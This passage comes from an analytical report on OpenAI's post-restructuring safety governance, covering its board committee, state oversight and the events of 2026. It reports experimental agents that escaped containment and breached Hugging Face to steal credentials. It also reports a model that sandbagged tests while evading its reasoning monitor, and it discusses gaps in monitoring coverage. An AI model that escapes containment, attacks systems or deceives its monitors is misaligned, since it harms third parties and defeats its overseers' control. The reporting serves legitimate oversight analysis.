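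The attorneys general are the remaining check. Bonta could ask the San Francisco Superior Court to enforce the memorandum, and both he and Jennings can act against directors who neglect a charity's mission. In principle, they could step in even if the committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). They would first have to find out, and then act quickly, because a company can release a model in an afternoon. Senior managers meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the charity's Mission and Strategy Committee are available twice a year, but nobody from the Safety and Security Committee has to attend. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to move its headquarters out of California, but it does not have to tell the state about disagreements between its safety committee and its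 managers.

The public might never hear of the dispute, because the memorandum does not require the company to list the committee's objections in the report it must publish each year on its progress toward the mission. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He partly answered the question in 2026, when he testified at Musk's trial.

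California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after experimental AI agents that the company was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the charity and the company as defendants. Attorney General Bonta sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business, so the case does not directly test the memorandum. He alleged that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If he is right, OpenAI is unlikely to reveal much at the quarterly meetings that it would rather keep private.

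The attack also showed that the committee's powers are unclear, because it involved models OpenAI had not released. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, but clause 11 mentions halting only releases. Whether the committee could have ordered OpenAI to stop a dangerous test depends on how broadly one reads "mitigation measures", or on the contract. California's attorney general is entitled to see that contract, but the public is not.

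### Two boards with mostly the same members

When the recapitalization took effect, Kolter was the only one of the charity's nine directors who did not also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The other eight must serve the mission as directors of the charity, but as company directors they must also weigh shareholders' interests on everything except safety and security. They must therefore weigh those interests when deciding on lobbying, which can affect safety a great deal. California's remedy is annual training on the difference between the two sets of duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer provides together with outside lawyers.

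Directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans early and don't have to rely on someone else's summary. Relying on summaries was a large part of the old board's trouble. But the overlap weakens the charity's main power, which is to choose the company's directors. Not For Private Gain argued that if the shared directors came to put the company first, this power would be "effectively meaningless" as a check and would mostly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

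Shareholders can remove a company director by a two-thirds vote, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the charity picks the replacements. If the charity voted its original 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to be in favor. The charity would keep its right to appoint directors even if it sold that stake, because the right belongs to a separate share called Class N, as the campaigner Catherine Bracy explained in Fortune (*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026). Investors therefore can't easily take over the board, though they would not need to if the directors already shared their views.

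Both states asked for slightly more separation between the charity's board and the company's within a year. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the charity had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not serve on the company's board. Clause 14 of the California memorandum requires "at least one current" charity director besides the chair to serve only on the charity's board.

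Christiano's appointment on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, satisfies Delaware's condition. Whether it satisfies California's depends on what "current" means. If it means in office in October 2025, he does not count, and one of the directors on both boards should have given up a seat at the company. If it means in office at the deadline, he counts. California probably intended the second reading, since it matches Delaware's condition and still produces a second director without duties to shareholders. His observer seat at the company breaks neither condition, because an observer is not a director. *OpenAI Report Card* also treated the appointment as compliant, but judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement and not the intent.

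Christiano joined because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk from AI if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary; compliance had little to do with his decision. He wrote that AI might soon do AI research by itself, and that within six months of full automation the field could make more algorithmic progress than in nearly a decade. He also thought that training agents to maximize reward could lead them to undermine human control and cover their tracks, and that recent incidents had shown this was more than a theory. He described his risk estimates of 4% and 15% as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

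He wanted the world to judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify, but his own committee does not yet meet that standard. He still works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but his recusal there prevents him from testing models from OpenAI or its rivals for the government while he oversees OpenAI's models. It also means the government's testers lose the help of one of the best-known researchers in the field.

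### Was the October 2025 settlement a gain or a loss?

The answer depends largely on the starting point used for comparison. From 2019, the charity managed the whole business, and profit came second to the mission in every decision. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending that arrangement and making the charity a minority shareholder with a budget for health care, education and science. Fortune reported that more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, urged the two attorneys general to intervene, arguing that the plan would remove safeguards OpenAI had called essential to its mission. In May 2025, after talks with both states, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control.

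Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers defended the revised plan in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta answering a coalition of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations. They wrote that the charity had "emerged stronger than ever" from November 2023, and cited its new directors and the reforms of March 2024. They also said OpenAI needed a new structure because many investors had refused to put money into the old one, and those who did invest had done so on the condition that OpenAI change it soon. That is a fair commercial reason, but it also suggests that investors with no seats on the board could shape how the board governed.

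The same letter described the company's directors as balancing the mission against shareholders' interests, with no exception for safety. The states had obtained that exception by October, so their intervention had a real effect. California Attorney General Bonta claimed in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions he obtained ensured OpenAI would prioritize safety. That claim is too strong, because the concessions require directors to put safety first but give outsiders few ways to check whether they do.

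In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission and a "significant downgrade" from the old structure. The charity had lost its right to govern any artificial general intelligence that OpenAI built. It also had a new reason to hurry, because it will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The group worried that this might bias the committee's decisions on releases. The incentive is probably weaker than a personal financial stake, because the money would go to the charity and not to the committee's members.

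Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought the committee would hardly matter. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, he called the charity's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the whole enterprise had functioned as a for-profit since November 2023. Kolter has since testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice, so Weissman's point about the lack of evidence no longer holds. He was still right to ask for examples of control being used rather than rely on formal powers.

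Some former employees were alarmed, while others were cautiously hopeful. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for artificial general intelligence until the company dissolved her team, testified that she worried the directors who arrived after Altman's return lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to The Mendocino Voice. Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, signed Not For Private Gain's mixed assessment. One of his co-signatories, Nathan Calvin of the nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice and that the commitments "could be a really big deal" or just words on paper. By May 2026, a coalition of California groups was less patient and asked Bonta to examine whether the charity's governance provided independent oversight at all, the Economic Security Project announced.

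### Can such a board resist investors?

Most legal scholars who have studied the question are doubtful. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, examined companies that give control to outsiders with no financial interest and found two weaknesses. Investors and partners who supply money and computing power have leverage whatever the bylaws say, and even a perfectly public-spirited director may give in to them rather than let the company fail. Such directors also know less than the managers they supervise, so they may miss a danger they would have been willing to act on. Kolter's and Christiano's expertise partly addresses this lack of knowledge, but it doesn't reduce the leverage of investors and partners, which defeated the board in November 2023.

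Employees can exert the same pressure as investors. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, argues that AI startups are unusually dependent on scarce talent and the resources of large technology companies, so a structure that restrains only shareholders leaves much of the danger in place. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compared OpenAI with Anthropic and Google and concluded that all three resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest, despite their different legal forms. The law professor Roberto Tallarita took Musk's lawsuit as a warning to governments that relying on companies to regulate themselves could be a fatal mistake.

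Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, viewed the public benefit corporation more favorably. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, he called it "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with aims beyond profit. He and Weiss disagree less than it seems, because a legal form can permit directors to put safety first without giving them the strength to do it.

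David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert witness for Musk in May 2026. He said that a charity's board must judge whether its chief executive serves the mission, and may dismiss one who does not. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that no board could accept this, even if the model turned out to be safe. He also thought that the charity had given up a lot in its 2023 agreement with Microsoft and in the recapitalization without properly valuing what it got in return.

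OpenAI's lawyer, Randall Jackson, attacked Schizer's expertise on cross-examination. Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. He replied that he did not need to understand AI to know what directors owe their charity. Jackson then pointed out that the charity's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford to pursue. Schizer answered that the charity could have had more.

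Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he based his opinions on facts that its lawyers had asked him to assume. The point about valuation is open to dispute. His view of the skipped review is harder to dismiss, because it follows from a mission that includes safety, and Murati's testimony supported at least part of those assumptions.

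## How has the board's safety oversight worked in practice?

### The safety researchers who left in 2024

The new board faced its first test in spring 2024, when people who had joined OpenAI to work on safety began to leave and explain why. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who forecast AI progress, quit in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticizing the company, although he expected to lose OpenAI equity that made up most of his family's wealth. Leike's complaint in May was partly about computing power. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of what it had secured, but he said the team had struggled to get enough for its research.

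Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, was gentler when he left in October. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, but that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. He left mainly to be more independent and publish more freely. OpenAI closed his team as he left, having already closed Leike's.

Most of OpenAI's response to the researchers' departures and the team closures came from management. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company released former employees from their non-disparagement terms and said others would take over the closed teams' work. The board's one documented response was to set up the Safety and Security Committee within two weeks of Leike's resignation. Outsiders still don't know whether the directors approved the closures or spoke to any of the researchers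 who left.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on Brundage's team, testified in 2026 that OpenAI had shifted from research toward products during her time there. OpenAI offered her colleagues other jobs, but she saw none in which she could continue the same work. She said it would be difficult to achieve the mission without that work, The Mendocino Voice reported. She also thought that at least one of OpenAI's rivals was probably worse. That comparison matters to a safety researcher choosing where to work, but the board's duty is to OpenAI. OpenAI said it would continue the team's work elsewhere after closing the team, but a separate team also has a leader who can take its worries to the directors.

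The first model the committee is on record as examining is o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that the committee and the board had reviewed o1's safety assessment and would get regular reports on later models. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four days before it announced that Altman had left the committee. If the review came before the release, Altman was probably still on the committee at the time.

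### Letters from Congress

In July 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman about the departures. They asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise on computing power, let the government test its next model before release, and stop penalizing employees who raised concerns. They also asked whether it planned to bring independent experts into its governance, for example through the new committee. Most of the committee's members worked for OpenAI at the time.

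Altman answered publicly that OpenAI would devote at least 20% of its computing resources to safety, give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model, and leave current and former employees free to speak. The computing commitment was weaker than it looked, because OpenAI had made the original promise when it announced Leike's team, whereas Altman now counted safety work across the whole company, which is much harder for an outsider to measure. On governance, the senators got part of what they had asked about when the employees left the committee in September and Kolter became chair, though there is no sign that the letter caused this.

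In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked questions closer to the board's job: who followed up on reports to the whistleblower hotline, how often products had bypassed safety protocols, and what protected OpenAI from Altman's financial conflicts of interest. Like the senators before them, they sent their questions to Altman. Directors could have answered all three with more authority, since the lawmakers were asking how well somebody supervised him.

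After security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, some lawmakers stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, an August 2026 article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

### The delays Kolter described

Kolter's May 2026 testimony is the best evidence that the committee has changed what OpenAI does. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more information before its final review had caused delays on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

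He was under oath, and the committee had no obvious reason to invent delays that OpenAI could disprove. But he did not identify the models, dates or risks, so his description could fit anything from a few days' wait for a missing test result to three months' wait over a dangerous capability. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret. Managers may have accepted the committee's authority even when they had strong reasons to object, or the committee may never have asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse.

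Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the charity was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders did not see the charity as an overseer. That reading may be too harsh, because Taylor had been asked whether the charity employed safety researchers. His answer was still odd, given that the charity's own committee has to approve the company's safety decisions.

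### Who knew about the agents before the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's experimental agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI did not realize its own models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

The committee's role after the attack is better documented than its role in any other episode that year. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident and that managers were regularly briefing the committee on new controls. A week later, the company said it would take the completed review to the committee and to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders that recommends what safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's advice,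 and the committee oversees those decisions.

Much less is known about what the committee heard before the attack. OpenAI admitted in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet as early as late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests within days. If those leaders lacked that information, a committee of part-time directors could hardly have had it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a training run and who can approve a restart. The post does not mention the committee's role in those rules.

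It is easier to hold the committee responsible for a gap in monitoring. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on the tests that led to the attack. The company later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The gap came from OpenAI's decision to concentrate monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, not from anyone's failure to spot a strange event in time. The committee oversees that kind of practice, but nobody has disclosed whether its members asked which tests the software covered.

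### The dispute over the preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Its duties reportedly went to senior staff in other teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and that the research leaders for each kind of risk reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the division of work between senior staff was not in dispute and that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a team still exists when its leaders are spread across the organization.

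The arrangement OpenAI described could work, since one executive still receives all the assessments. But models may combine abilities from several areas, so the committee could become more dependent on that executive for an overall view. Neither the newspaper's account nor OpenAI's reply, as Constantin reported them, indicates whether the directors had any say in the change.

### Pauses, releases and a shelved model

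On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Eleven days later it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release, and said it was also holding back its largest planned training run (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its development over safety.

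The framework had committed OpenAI to stopping development at the Critical level until it had adequate safeguards, so the pause was not entirely voluntary. The company had also just had an embarrassing containment failure. But it had prepared for a stock market listing that year, and it described the costs and delays to its research as great. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki briefed reporters on the changes, which included rewriting the framework. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the committee.

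For oversight, it matters more who approved the restart. Managers can take precautions without a board's permission, but independent directors can be useful in checking a company's judgment that its precautions are sufficient. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Neither OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which gave that judgment, nor its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, mentions the committee. Christiano did not join the board until the week after the release, so he could not have voted on either the restart or the release.

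The committee would have had at least two safety issues to discuss. The framework did not specify safeguards for a model at the Critical level, because OpenAI had intended to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was therefore improvising safeguards when it needed them. Astra was also harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the software that read its reasoning, the model could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught.

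OpenAI had reasonable evidence in favor of the release. In tests modeled on the July incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior. A careful committee might well have approved the release on those results. But on 9 September OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures did not prove the model was reliable in every setting. A committee should hear that kind of caveat before a launch, and outsiders can't tell whether this one did.

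TechCrunch reported in September that the committee had the final say on releases, but that Kolter had not commented on the incidents. Later that month, OpenAI paused work again. It disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework for this.

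On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Her explanation is good evidence that safety tests can stop a commercial product at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that independent directors stopped this one.

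The committee may have influenced these decisions without appearing in any announcement. Managers who need its approval might shelve a weak model before asking, so an effective committee would rarely have to refuse. This is plausible because Kolter testified that his committee had caused delays, which the public learned about only because of a lawsuit. But managers had other reasons to act, including their own framework, the damage from July and pressure from staff, 394 of whom had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. The public evidence fits management acting on its own somewhat better, because managers explained the decisions and OpenAI had readily mentioned the committee in July. Evidence of independence would be far stronger if the committee had refused a release that management wanted, but no such case is public.

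OpenAI's legal obligations may also matter more in future than its voluntary ones. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union, and California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. Not For Private Gain noted that the framework lacks the commitment to stop development at the Critical level and largely covers models released to outside users. The July attack came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee's oversight is most needed for such models because the enforceable rules cover them least.

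### The October 2026 appeal to the committee

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni addressed their letter of 8 October to the committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. They did not explain who sits on the council or what it can decide. Of the three bodies, only the committee has a publicly documented power to overrule the company. Before their dismissal, Korbak and Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang helped lead OpenAI's program for making structured safety arguments.

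OpenAI said the three safety team members it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to the investigation (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The three said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, which the company disputed (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

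Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. He said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's stated reason in her case was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed. She said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

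Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues wrote that he had done this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. If that is accurate, some directors were talking directly to safety staff, which is a better channel of information than the old board seems to have had. Some directors would also have known at least part of the background to a disputed dismissal. The three also denied leaking details of Astra's design to the press, and said that nobody at OpenAI had asked them about a rumor involving a board-level memo.

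They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company. Altman had said on 12 September that independent evaluators would get ongoing access like that of employees.
2. It should not pursue developments that make its most advanced models harder to monitor, for as long as it relies on monitoring to keep them safe.
3. It should let safety researchers raise concerns and work closely with outside experts, and set clear rules for doing so.

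The second recommendation gave the committee a technical question that its members could decide, since GPT-6 Astra had already become harder to monitor. The third concerned how the committee gets its information. McCauley learned about the early release in India when an employee approached a director, and employees who fear dismissal are less likely to do that. This would be a drawback even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, and outsiders cannot judge those grounds from what either side has published.

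The company defended its decision in an internal memo and in public. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* covered the company's response to the claim that safety workers would now be afraid to speak. No reply from the committee has become public. The committee may have heard the three researchers privately, and employment disputes are a good reason for discretion, but it could have answered their recommendations without discussing why they lost their jobs.

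### California's suit

California's suit of 16 November may reveal more about the directors' conduct than the letter did. Attorney General Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had conceded in August that, in hindsight, it should have responded faster to some early signals. It also argued that the agents had exploited previously unknown flaws to escape an environment it had tested, which makes the exact attack harder to foresee even if the general danger was obvious.

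The charity is a defendant alongside the company, so the state can ask what the charity's directors knew as well as what managers did. If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to hand over the committee's minutes and briefing papers, which might show whether committee members heard about the agents before July and whether they approved the restart in August.
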